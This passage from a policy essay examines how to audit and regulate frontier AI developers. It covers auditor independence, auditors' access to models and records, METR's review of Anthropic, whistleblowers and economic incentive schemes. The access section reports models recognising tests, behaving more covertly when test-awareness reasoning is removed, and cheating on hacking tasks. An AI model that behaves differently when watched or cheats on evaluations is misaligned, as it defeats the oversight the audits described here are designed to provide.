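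Back-checks could also work for AI audits, at least for results that a second team can reproduce. If an auditor reports that a model fails 12 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, another team can rerun a random fifth of them. A bonus for accuracy also requires reproducible results. Neither would help much with a judgment such as how much AI is speeding up a company's research, on which two competent teams could honestly disagree.

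Random assignment is harder for AI audits. Gujarat had many auditors who could all take the same air sample, but a team that specialises in biological weapons can't readily replace one that specialises in hacking. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team (Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). If only three teams are qualified, a developer can also build close relationships with all of them. But the lottery in Gujarat mattered because it stopped plants from choosing their auditors, and a regulator can do the same for AI developers by appointing auditors itself and rotating them every few years.

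The auditors who worked under both systems became more accurate, so an AI regulator may be able to get better reports from existing teams by changing who hires them. That is encouraging for a field with few qualified people. The regulator would still need to act on what the auditors find. Gujarat's board had cut off water or electricity to almost a tenth of the plants in the year before the study, whereas a New York regulator with an accurate report could impose a first fine of at most $1 million.

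### Boeing employees who certified for the regulator

A regulator short of experts may be tempted to rely on the company's. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this programme. Boeing paid and managed them, and a few dozen FAA officials oversaw them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had known of the danger for years. In a 2012 simulator session, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond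 within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency.

These employees had the access that outside auditors lack, but they also had a reason to stay silent. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The FAA's own officials also made mistakes, so delegation alone does not explain the crashes. Congress kept the system because the FAA could not replace so many engineers. In December 2020, however, Congress required the agency to approve the individual employees and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work.

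An AI regulator that accepted certificates from developers' own safety teams would run the same risk. It would also have less experience to rely on than the FAA, which had been testing aircraft for decades.

### Four kinds of auditor for AI

The main proposals for auditing AI differ in who selects the auditor, who pays, and who bears the consequences of a bad audit. The table shows the usual form of each.

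| Auditor | Who selects it | Who pays | Who loses if the audit is wrong | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The public, and perhaps the officials' careers | Officials, who decide what to publish |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The verifier, which can lose its licence | The developer and the licensing authority |
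| Insurers | The developer, from insurers willing to cover it | The developer, through premiums | The insurer, up to the limit of the policy | The insurer and the developer |
| Auditors the developer hires | The developer | The developer | The auditor's reputation | The developer, and others if the contract allows |

Government evaluators have no client to please, though critics doubt that they can keep up. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that traditional regulation is unlikely to adapt quickly enough. A ministry will also struggle to match developers' salaries. But evaluators only need to be good at testing models, which takes fewer people than building them. The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that a government body can do this. For example, it caught all five models it examined cheating on hacking tasks. A government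 can also hire outside experts for specific jobs, as Gujarat did with its engineering colleges.

Private verifiers are meant to combine public goals with private expertise. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators, and every developer must buy oversight from one of them. In Ball's voluntary version, a developer that opts in must meet a higher standard of care, and in return nobody can sue it under tort law (the law of compensation for harm) when customers misuse its models.

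In both versions verifiers compete for developers' business, which LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes as a key design flaw. The threat of losing its licence may not be enough to stop a verifier from being lenient to keep clients. Suppose a verifier's business is worth $200 million, and being lenient adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster that would end the business. Leniency then costs the verifier $2 million a year on average, so it would rather be lenient than lose a client worth $5 million a year.

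Supporters can reply that competition also keeps verifiers' methods up to date, and Ball's framework includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. A legislature could, for example, cancel a developer's legal protection if its verifier proves negligent, which would give the developer a reason to choose a careful one. It could also keep the licences but let the regulator assign verifiers and pay them from a levy. That would resemble the Gujarat system and meet LawAI's objection while keeping the private experts.

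LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance because an insurer that misjudges a risk pays for the mistake. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage, and its policy covers all of it. A fair annual premium is $50 million. If a safeguard would halve the risk, the insurer can offer to cut the premium by $25 million, and the developer will install the safeguard if it costs less than that.

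This fails for the largest disasters because the insurer would pay only a small part of the damage. If the damage would be $500 billion and the policy still covers $5 billion, the safeguard is worth $2.5 billion a year to society but only $25 million to the insurer. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Nuclear power is the usual counterexample because it had the same problem, but its US insurance scheme would not cover a $500 billion disaster either. Each US reactor owner buys about $500 million of private cover, and after a serious accident all of them must contribute to a fund of about $16 billion, so each has a stake in the safety of the others. Insurance therefore suits moderate harms better, and it only works if developers are liable for harm. Ball's legal protection would remove some of that liability.

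Auditors that developers hire directly have the same conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's reports. But they can start immediately, without a new law or agency, and companies may show them things they would not yet show a government. A contract can also guarantee the auditor's right to publish, which the Gujarat auditors' ordinary clients had no reason to offer.

### What US laws, bills and the accord require

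Illinois has gone further than other states. According to Transparency Coalition, its SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and the publication of results. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), dates the first audits to 2028.

Other states are still building a market for verifiers. Connecticut has set up a pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates will help a developer in court but won't protect it completely. Virginia has ordered a study. LawAI reports that California's SB 813, which would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits, failed in this year's session. Transparency Coalition, writing later, lists the bill as enacted, in a form that has a state agency convene working groups on standards.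 The coalition also describes a companion measure, AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state.

Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. On 15 September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including the audits. It was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement of this kind. LawAI's criticism also applies to the bill, since developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers.

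The White House accord of September 2026 had no dates until December. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the six companies had agreed to, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Hire an external auditor | Have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place |
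| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |
| Announce a timetable for technical safety controls | |

The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for completing an audit. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors will check. A developer could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm with little expertise and showing it very little.

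### From queries to internal records

Access determines what even an honest auditor can find. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outsiders who can only send a model questions and read its answers, known as black-box access, can no longer make reliable judgments about deception. Deeper access adds the following:

| What the auditor gets | What it can check |
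|---|---|
| Queries and answers only | What an ordinary user could make the model do |
| The raw chain of thought, meaning the reasoning a model writes before it answers | Whether the model writes that it may be in a test |
| A version with fewer safeguards, and permission to train it further | What the model could do if someone removed its safeguards |
| Activations, the numbers inside the model as it works, and tools for changing them | Whether the model recognises a test without writing so |
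| The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Anything above, using the auditor's own methods |
| Internal records and interviews with staff | Which tests the developer ran, what it knew, and when |

Apollo tests models for deception and would gain from wider access, but experiments support its case. In a project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of the o3 model. Removing passages in which the model considered whether it was in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An auditor who could only query the model couldn't have run this experiment. Anthropic, which can examine its own models' activations, found unspoken signs of test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5 per cent, while the model mentioned its suspicion at a rate of only 0.8 per cent.

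Apollo Research proposes a rule of parity, under which outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. This is a good rule for a regulator that knows less than the firm, because officials don't have to work out in advance which tools matter. It also discourages developers from withholding a tool, since their own testers would have to do without it. The main danger of this access is theft, especially of model weights. Apollo suggests running sensitive tests in isolated environments, so that auditors can use the model without taking a copy away.

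Parity covers tools for testing models, but some of an auditor's questions are about the company. Testing a finished model can't show how many earlier tests the developer discarded. Records can, though a large archive may be useless without someone to explain it. Chiodo told Krywko, "These auditors need access to people, primarily."

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the most extensive outside audit of a frontier developer so far, METR used records and interviews to investigate how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The audit ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took staff time equal to two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but it used free tokens (computing credit for Anthropic's models), mostly to analyse data.

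METR's access had grown quickly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but requested no redactions. For the study of research speed, Anthropic provided data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor received access to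 them.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with clear goals about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. Scores on Anthropic's composite benchmark had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, and a regulator that could only survey staff would have got a very misleading number.

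Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that they made the work harder to check. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

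The right to disclose redactions is valuable. In Dye's theory, a firm can hide bad news because outsiders don't know whether it has any evidence. Disclosed redactions show them that evidence exists and which conclusions rest on it, though not what it contains. A regulator could do better by requiring the full version for itself and letting the developer redact only the public one, which would protect Anthropic's secrets from its rivals just as well.

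METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what access to a private version can reveal. The public version of the August report put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of 2, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, though it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. The public wording wasn't false, so a penalty for lying would not have applied. Someone had to compare the two versions to see how much uncertainty the public one left out.

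METR takes no fee, but its independence is still limited. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, but METR depends on Anthropic for access. A legal right of access would help because companies could not then punish a harsh report by withdrawing access.

Working inside a company also puts social pressure on auditors. By October six METR employees had desks and equipment at Anthropic (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that embedding auditors was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She may be right about long stays, but METR's criticism of the August report came out of eleven weeks of close contact, which suggests that auditors on a short assignment with a right to publish can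 remain critical. Rotating auditors regularly would be an easy precaution.

### What whistleblowers add

Employees can report things that no auditor thought to ask about. They also raise the chance of catching a lie without increasing the audit budget. In the earlier example, the regulator audited 40 per cent of reports and found half of the lies in them, so it caught 20 per cent of liars. If an employee also has an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting the lie, the regulator catches 36 per cent. The penalty needed to deter a lie worth $200 million then falls from $1 billion to about $556 million.

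Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that reports from employees matter. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases, auditors 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, 7 per cent. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where American law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 per cent in other industries.

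California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a problem by chance may not be covered. Auditors from another organisation probably aren't either, even if they work on site. The law offers no reward for reporting. Judging by the health-care figures, that seems a missed opportunity, since a senior AI researcher who reports may be putting millions of dollars in shares at risk. OpenAI once threatened, in its exit agreements, to take vested shares from departing employees if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms in 2024, after journalists published them.

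A whistleblower sees only part of a company and may misread what they see, so a tip works best as a reason to start an audit. Protecting whistleblowers also makes audits more reliable, because a developer that withholds records from its auditor has to trust everyone who knows about them to stay quiet.

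## Offering developers a menu of obligations

Auditors can check whether a developer ran a test, but they can't look up how much less useful its model would become under a stricter safeguard. That is partly a judgment, which the developer's engineers are best placed to make. A regulator can still learn something by offering a choice of obligations and watching which one the developer picks. Economists call this a screening menu if different types of developer choose different options. Baron and Myerson worked out the best menu for regulating a monopoly whose costs the regulator can't observe. The example below follows Armstrong and Sappington's account of their work, but replaces a utility's output with safeguards and uses invented numbers.

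### Safeguards at two possible costs

Suppose q units of safeguards are worth 12q − q²/2 to society, in millions of dollars, so each further unit is worth less than the one before. A unit costs the developer either $2 million or $4 million, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. The regulator pays for the safeguards and gives the developer's profit no weight.

A regulator that knew each developer's costs would request more safeguards until another unit would cost as much as it was worth. It would pay a low-cost developer 20 for 10 units and a high-cost developer 32 for 8 units. The public would gain 50 from the first deal and 32 from the second, or 41 on average.

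A regulator that doesn't know the developer's costs can't offer those two deals, because a low-cost developer would claim high costs, spend 16 to install 8 units, and collect 32. To make honesty equally profitable, the regulator has to let the low-cost developer earn the same profit of 16 for installing 10 units. This profit, called the information rent, equals the difference in unit cost (2) times the number of units in the high-cost option (8).

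The regulator can therefore cut the rent by shrinking the high-cost option:

| Units in the high-cost option | Public's gain from a high-cost developer | Rent of a low-cost developer | Public's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 16 | 33 |
| 7 | 31.5 | 14 | 33.75 |
| 6 | 30 | 12 | 34 |
| 5 | 27.5 | 10 | 33.75 |

The best menu pays 32 for 10 units or 24 for 6 units. A low-cost developer earns a profit of 12 from either option, so a small bonus is enough to make it choose 10 units. A high-cost developer breaks even on 6 units and would lose 8 on 10 units. If the regulator instead sets one rule for both developers, the best rule pays 32 for 8 units, which gives the public 32.

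The menu changes only the high-cost developer's safeguard level because only the low-cost developer is tempted to lie. Requiring more or less than 10 units from the low-cost developer would waste money or give up worthwhile safeguards, without making any lie less attractive.

The general formula for the high-cost level in this example is

q<sub>H</sub> = 12 − 4 − 2 × (1 − α) × φ/(1 − φ),

where φ is the chance that the developer has low costs and α is the weight the regulator gives to profit. If α is 1, the level stays at 8, because the regulator doesn't mind the rent. If α is 0 and at least 80 per cent of developers have low costs, the level falls to zero and the regulator does best to turn high-cost developers away.

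This part of the theory would be hard to defend in public, because the regulator knowingly accepts too few safeguards on one developer's model in order to save money on another's. If the first model then caused an accident, few people would accept the savings as a justification.

### Paying for benefits or sharing costs

In Loeb and Magat's scheme, the regulator pays the developer the whole social value of its safeguards. The developer then chooses the ideal 10 or 8 units without a menu, but it keeps the entire gain of 50 or 32. The regulator could charge an entry fee, though a high-cost developer would refuse to pay more than 32. With a fee of 32, the public gains 32, the same as under the single rule.

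In Laffont and Tirole's scheme, the regulator sees the bill but not the effort that went into keeping it down. Suppose a security programme costs $90 million at an efficient developer and $100 million at an inefficient one if managers make no effort to economise. Saving x million causes them trouble that the developer values at x²/40 million. With equal chances and no weight on profit, the best menu is:

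- a fixed $82.5 million, from which the developer keeps whatever it doesn't spend; or
- a refund of actual costs up to $90 million, plus a fee of $2.5 million.

The efficient developer takes the fixed sum. It cuts its spending to $70 million, puts in $10 million worth of effort, and keeps $2.5 million. The inefficient developer takes the refund, cuts its spending by $10 million, and breaks even. The regulator pays $87.5 million on average. It would pay $90 million if it offered both developers the same fixed price, and $95 million if it refunded every bill.

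This would suit safeguards whose costs appear in a developer's accounts, such as guards, secure computers or outside testers. It wouldn't help when a safeguard makes a model less useful, because that loss is never recorded as an expense.

### Regulators that command rather than pay

One objection is that AI regulators don't pay developers for safeguards. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the European Commission's enforcement powers, none of which involves paying developers. EU law also restricts subsidies in general. *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy* (Wei and Zou, 2025) mentions a French ferry company that had to repay €220 million of illegal state aid.

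Wei and Zou adapt Baron and Myerson's problem to a regulator that can tax a monopoly but not subsidise it. When the regulator should intervene at all, the best policy is often to tax only prices above a benchmark, at rates that rise with the price. Firms with low costs then price freely or charge the benchmark, firms with middling costs charge the benchmark, and firms with high costs pay the tax or close. Wei and Zou describe freedom to set prices as a weaker reward than money. A subsidy only transfers money, but a firm that uses its freedom to charge more sells less, so some of the gains from trade are lost. Even a regulator that values profit as highly as consumers' gains therefore can't reach the ideal outcome.

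An AI regulator could offer faster review, wider market access or lighter reporting. Suppose the standard review takes 40 days, and each day saved is worth $1 million to either developer. The regulator can then reproduce the best menu by cutting 32 days for a developer that installs 10 units and 24 days for one that installs 6. This costs taxpayers nothing, but each day cut makes the public less safe unless the standard review was longer than it needed to be.

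Developers may also value a day differently. In this example, a low-cost developer that values a day at less than $1 million would choose 6 units, and a high-cost developer that values it at more than $2 million would choose 10. The menu would then sort developers by impatience rather than by cost.

If developers badly want to be in its market, a regulator with the power to levy charges can do better by demanding 12 units from everyone and charging for any shortfall what it costs the public, which is (12 − q)²/2. A low-cost developer does best to install 10 units and pay a charge of 2, and a high-cost developer to install 8 and pay 8. A fully informed regulator would choose these same levels, and the regulator pays nothing. In effect, this is Loeb and Magat's scheme with the payments reversed. The low-cost developer still ends up 18 better off than the high-cost one, but the money comes from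 its own sales rather than from the public.

The charge works only if market access is worth at least 40 to a high-cost developer, which would otherwise leave the market or keep its model for internal use. Access to a market as large as the EU is probably worth far more than that to a frontier developer. Putting a price on the shortfall is harder than meeting this condition.

A regulator that pays developers can still avoid leaving them a rent if countervailing incentives cancel out. In this example, they would cancel out if low unit costs came from a safety laboratory that cost between 16 and 20, and the regulator refunded the laboratory's cost to any developer that chose 10 units.

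### The EU's code of practice as a menu

The EU already lets developers of general-purpose models choose whether to sign its code of practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that officials will concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the code. It says that developers that don't sign have to explain how their own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

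If the costs were right, officials could learn how careful a developer is from whether it signs the code or accepts the extra requests. Suppose following the code costs a careful developer $10 million a year and a careless one $60 million, while the extra requests cost either one $30 million. Only the careful developer would sign, so officials would know to inspect the other.

In practice the choice has revealed little, because most large Western developers made the same one. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, so its refusal isn't clear evidence of carelessness.

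A careless developer can also sign. The Commission said it would not necessarily treat incomplete compliance just after signing as a breach, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. Lighter scrutiny is a poor reward because it's worth most to a developer with something to hide. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The Office could discourage careless developers from signing by auditing a fixed share of signatories at random, while still sparing signatories routine paperwork.

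### A bond or a delay

When regulators can't tell how dangerous a model is, the menu needs an option that costs more for a developer whose model is more dangerous. Suppose a developer can either accept testing, which removes the danger but delays release at a cost of $100 million, or release at once and post a bond that it forfeits after a serious incident. Without testing, the chance of an incident is either 1 or 10 per cent, and only the developer knows which.

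| Bond | Expected loss at 1% risk | Expected loss at 10% risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $5 million | $50 million | Both developers release at once |
| $3 billion | $30 million | $300 million | Only the safer developer releases at once |
| $12 billion | $120 million | $1.2 billion | Both choose testing |

Any bond between $1 billion and $10 billion separates the two. The state pays nothing, and the safer model reaches the market without delay.

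The menu can reveal only what a developer believes. With a $3 billion bond, a developer releases at once if it thinks the risk is below 3.3 per cent, even if the true risk is 10 per cent. With a $9 billion bond, it would choose the test unless it thought the risk was below about 1.1 per cent. But then a safe developer that slightly overestimated its risk would also choose the test, needlessly. If the developer of a dangerous model sincerely puts the risk at 1 per cent, no bond will make it choose differently from a safe developer. OpenAI's slowness to notice the Hugging Face attack suggests that overconfidence is a serious possibility.

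A bond, like a fine, is a weaker deterrent when a developer has limited assets. If the bond is only a promise to pay, a developer with $600 million and a 10 per cent risk of having to pay expects to lose only $60 million. That is less than the cost of testing, so the developer releases the dangerous model.

The regulator can demand the money in advance, but this makes the bond more expensive for every developer. Suppose developers pay 8 per cent a year to raise money and the deposit lasts six months. Each then loses another 4 per cent of the bond, and the range of bond sizes that separates safe developers from less safe ones shrinks to between about $0.7 billion and $2 billion. If the bond were $3 billion, even the safe developer would choose testing. A developer with $600 million couldn't post the smallest workable bond unless an insurer backed it, however safe its model was.

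Texas tried something similar in 2001, when it required oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms' environmental performance improved substantially and their production fell. Large drillers barely changed, and the small firms with the worst records left the market, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. This is good evidence that making firms put up money in advance can drive out those relying on bankruptcy. But insurers could base premiums on a driller's safety history, which a new AI model doesn't have.

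The protection from lawsuits in Ball's framework appeals most to the more dangerous developer, which is the opposite of a bond's effect. If an incident would lead to $3 billion in damages, protection is worth $30 million to the safer developer and $300 million to the more dangerous one. If meeting the standard costs $100 million, only the more dangerous developer opts in. That may be a good result if the standard makes its model safe. But if the developer can meet the standard without making its model safe, the public loses the right to sue the developer more likely to cause an incident.

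### Tests that bad products are not worth entering

A compulsory test can deter a developer that knows its product is bad, even without a bond. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) describes a drug company that must spend $10 million on a trial, which 80 per cent of effective drugs and 5 per cent of ineffective ones pass. If an approved drug earns $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to earn $5 million, less than the trial costs, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects $50 million and runs the trial. In that case, with 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 per cent of approved drugs don't work.

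To keep bad products out, a regulator must ensure that the chance of wrongly approving one, multiplied by the profit from approval, does not exceed the cost of the trial. Bates and colleagues apply this to simplified versions of the FDA's standards, assuming a trial cost of $50 million. If a drug must succeed in two trials, a placebo passes about once in 1,600 attempts, so testing one is profitable on average only if approval is worth more than $80 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, a placebo passes about 5 per cent of the time, and the threshold falls to about $1 billion.

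The same rule is demanding for AI. If testing costs a developer $100 million in delay and release is worth $10 billion, the rule requires that a dangerous model have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing. Current tests may not be that reliable, since models can often detect when they are being tested. But this approach has a big practical advantage over Baron and Myerson's, because the regulator needs to know only how much a release could earn, not how common each type of developer is.

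Bates and colleagues assume that the company knows whether its product works. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) drops this assumption. The applicant has only a private estimate of its product's quality, and the regulator offers several tests at different prices to learn about that estimate. Suppose release is worth $1 billion and dangerous models always fail. One test costs $20 million and passes half of safe models, while a more thorough one costs $220 million and passes 80 per cent of them. A developer will pay for the thorough test only if it thinks its model is more than two-thirds likely to be safe. The regulator can learn from this choice how confident the developer is, which is useful when developers don't fully understand their own models.

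### Checklists that incentives cannot enforce

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask which rules a regulator could enforce just by offering a menu of licences. In their theory, a developer pays an entry fee and picks a licence, which caps what it may charge for its service, based on the service's test results. A perfect menu makes entry unprofitable for every developer that breaks the rule and profitable for every developer that meets it. They prove that such a menu exists only if the set of rule-breaking services is closed and convex (a "credal set"). Roughly, this means that any random mixture of services that break the rule must also break it.

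Many checklists fail this condition. Suppose a service must refuse at least 80 per cent of dangerous requests about hacking and at least 80 per cent of those about biological weapons:

| Service | Refuses on hacking | Refuses on biology | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 70% | No |
| Model B | 70% | 100% | No |
| Each request goes to A or B at random | 85% | 85% | Yes |

A licence's expected value for the mixture is the average of its values for A and B. If neither A nor B is profitable under any licence, the mixture isn't either, even though it meets the rule. The regulator must therefore either exclude the mixture or admit at least one service that breaks the rule.

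The regulator could instead set a limit on the average refusal rate, which satisfies the condition. But then a model that refuses every hacking request could meet the limit while helping with many requests about biological weapons. For severe dangers it's better to keep the checklist and treat mixtures of failing models as failures too, which Singh and colleagues offer as the cautious alternative. This excludes every service that doesn't comply, along with some that do.

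They tested a licence of this type on image classifiers that sort land birds from water birds. One classifier relied on the picture's background, and the other had training that discouraged this. With enough test pictures, the better classifier's licence rose to the maximum value of 250, while the worse one couldn't recover its entry fee of 15. Sorting bird pictures is much easier to test than a frontier model's dangerous abilities. The theorem also covers only incentives, so it doesn't apply to a regulator that can inspect a model and ban it.

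### An auction for extra safety

A fixed safety standard gives developers no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction that would reward them for doing so. Every model must reach a minimum safety score. The regulator then randomly pairs the models that pass and gives the developer of the safer model in each pair a prize, such as a tax credit or faster approval. This is an all-pay auction because the losers don't get back what they spent on safety.

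Suppose meeting the standard costs $100 million, and each developer values the prize at between nothing and $100 million, with every value equally likely. Bornstein and colleagues' formula implies that a developer that values the prize at $v million spends v²/200 million dollars more than the minimum. A developer that values it at $80 million spends an extra $32 million, and the average extra spending is about $17 million. In their simulations, the auction raised compliance by 20 per cent and participation by 15 per cent compared with a standard alone.

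The auction doesn't solve the problem of hidden costs or hidden danger. The theory assumes that reaching a given safety score costs every developer the same, that developers differ only in how much they value release and the prize, and that the regulator can measure safety accurately with a single score. There are also so few frontier developers that they might agree not to outspend each other. A prize for exceeding the standard would be most useful for properties that can already be measured well, such as resistance to a known type of attack.

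### When one rule for everyone is best

A single rule can drive useful products out of the market. In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (March 2026), the Harvard economist Roland Fryer also blamed private information for the difficulty of regulating AI. He says companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that were fairer than human judgment because they weren't worth the legal risk. In the safeguards example, a regulator that orders 8 units without paying for them will lose a high-cost developer that values market access at less than 32.

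Fryer's diagnosis is right, but his example is weak evidence against uniform rules for frontier models. It concerns firms that use hiring software and can easily return to human recruiters, and the only support for his claim that the algorithms were fairer is his own account. Pooling (giving every type of developer the same terms) is also the best a regulator can do in several situations.

One is when the developers that should do more also pay the most to do it. Suppose the high-cost developer has the more dangerous model, so that its safeguards are worth 20q − q²/2. Ideally, the low-cost developer would now install 10 units and the high-cost one 16. The extra six units cost the high-cost developer 24, so the regulator would have to pay at least that much more for them. But the low-cost developer could install them for 12, so it would take the deal too. Armstrong and Sappington explain that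 in such cases a regulator may do best to offer every firm the same deal. With these numbers, it should pay each developer 48 for 12 units. This may often happen with AI, because a more capable model can be both more dangerous and more expensive to restrict.

Pooling is also right when the possible harm is very large. If an incident would cost society $50 billion, even a 1 per cent risk amounts to an expected loss of $500 million, so the regulator should require the $100 million test for both models. The choice between a bond and a test is useful only if the harm lies between $1 billion and $10 billion, because the test is then worth running on one model but not the other.

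A regulator with nothing to offer and no power to tax will also get a good deal of pooling. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) finds that the best way for such a regulator to regulate a monopoly is a single price cap. In its example, a firm with unit cost c would like to charge (1 + c)/2. Under a cap of 0.7, a firm with a cost of 0.2 charges 0.6, one with a cost of 0.5 charges the cap, and one with a cost of 0.8 closes. The cap should be higher if the regulator takes closures into account. The equivalent for AI is a minimum level of safeguards. Some developers will exceed it, some will do exactly what it requires, and others will leave.

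Finally, a menu built on bad estimates can do worse than a single rule. The options of 10 and 6 units were best when half of developers had low costs. If fewer than a quarter do, the public gains less from that menu than the 32 it would gain from asking every developer for 8 units. AI regulators have little basis for such estimates. Even at best, the menu gains the public only 2 more than the single rule, and the cost of running the menu could easily cancel that out.

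A more cautious menu avoids this risk by keeping the rule of 8 units for 32 and adding the option of 10 units for 36. A low-cost developer earns 16 from either, so a token bonus is again enough for it to choose the stricter option, and the public then gains 34 from it instead of 32. High-cost developers stay with the old rule. Apart from the cost of running it, this menu is at least as good for the public as the single rule, whatever the share of low-cost developers, and no developer weakens its safeguards. An AI regulator that wants to try a menu should start with one adequate rule for everyone and a modest reward for developers that choose to do more.

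## Revising the terms as the regulator learns: the record of utility regulation

British and American utility regulators have offered menus to real companies, and the British regulators could later compare the companies' forecasts with their actual spending. Regulators also reset their terms every few years. This gives a company a reason to hide good results, which it wouldn't have if it chose from a menu only once.

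### From repaying costs to capping prices

For most of the twentieth century, American regulators set a utility's prices to cover its costs plus a fair return on its investment. Suppose a water company spends $60 million a year on operations, loses $10 million a year to wear and tear, and has $300 million invested, on which the regulator allows an 8 per cent return. It may collect 60 + 10 + 24 = $94 million a year from customers. If it cuts its operating costs by $5 million, the regulator cuts its allowed revenue by the same amount at the next review, and its profit returns to $24 million. The company therefore has little reason to economise. Its profit also grows with its investment, so it may build more than customers need, as Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962.

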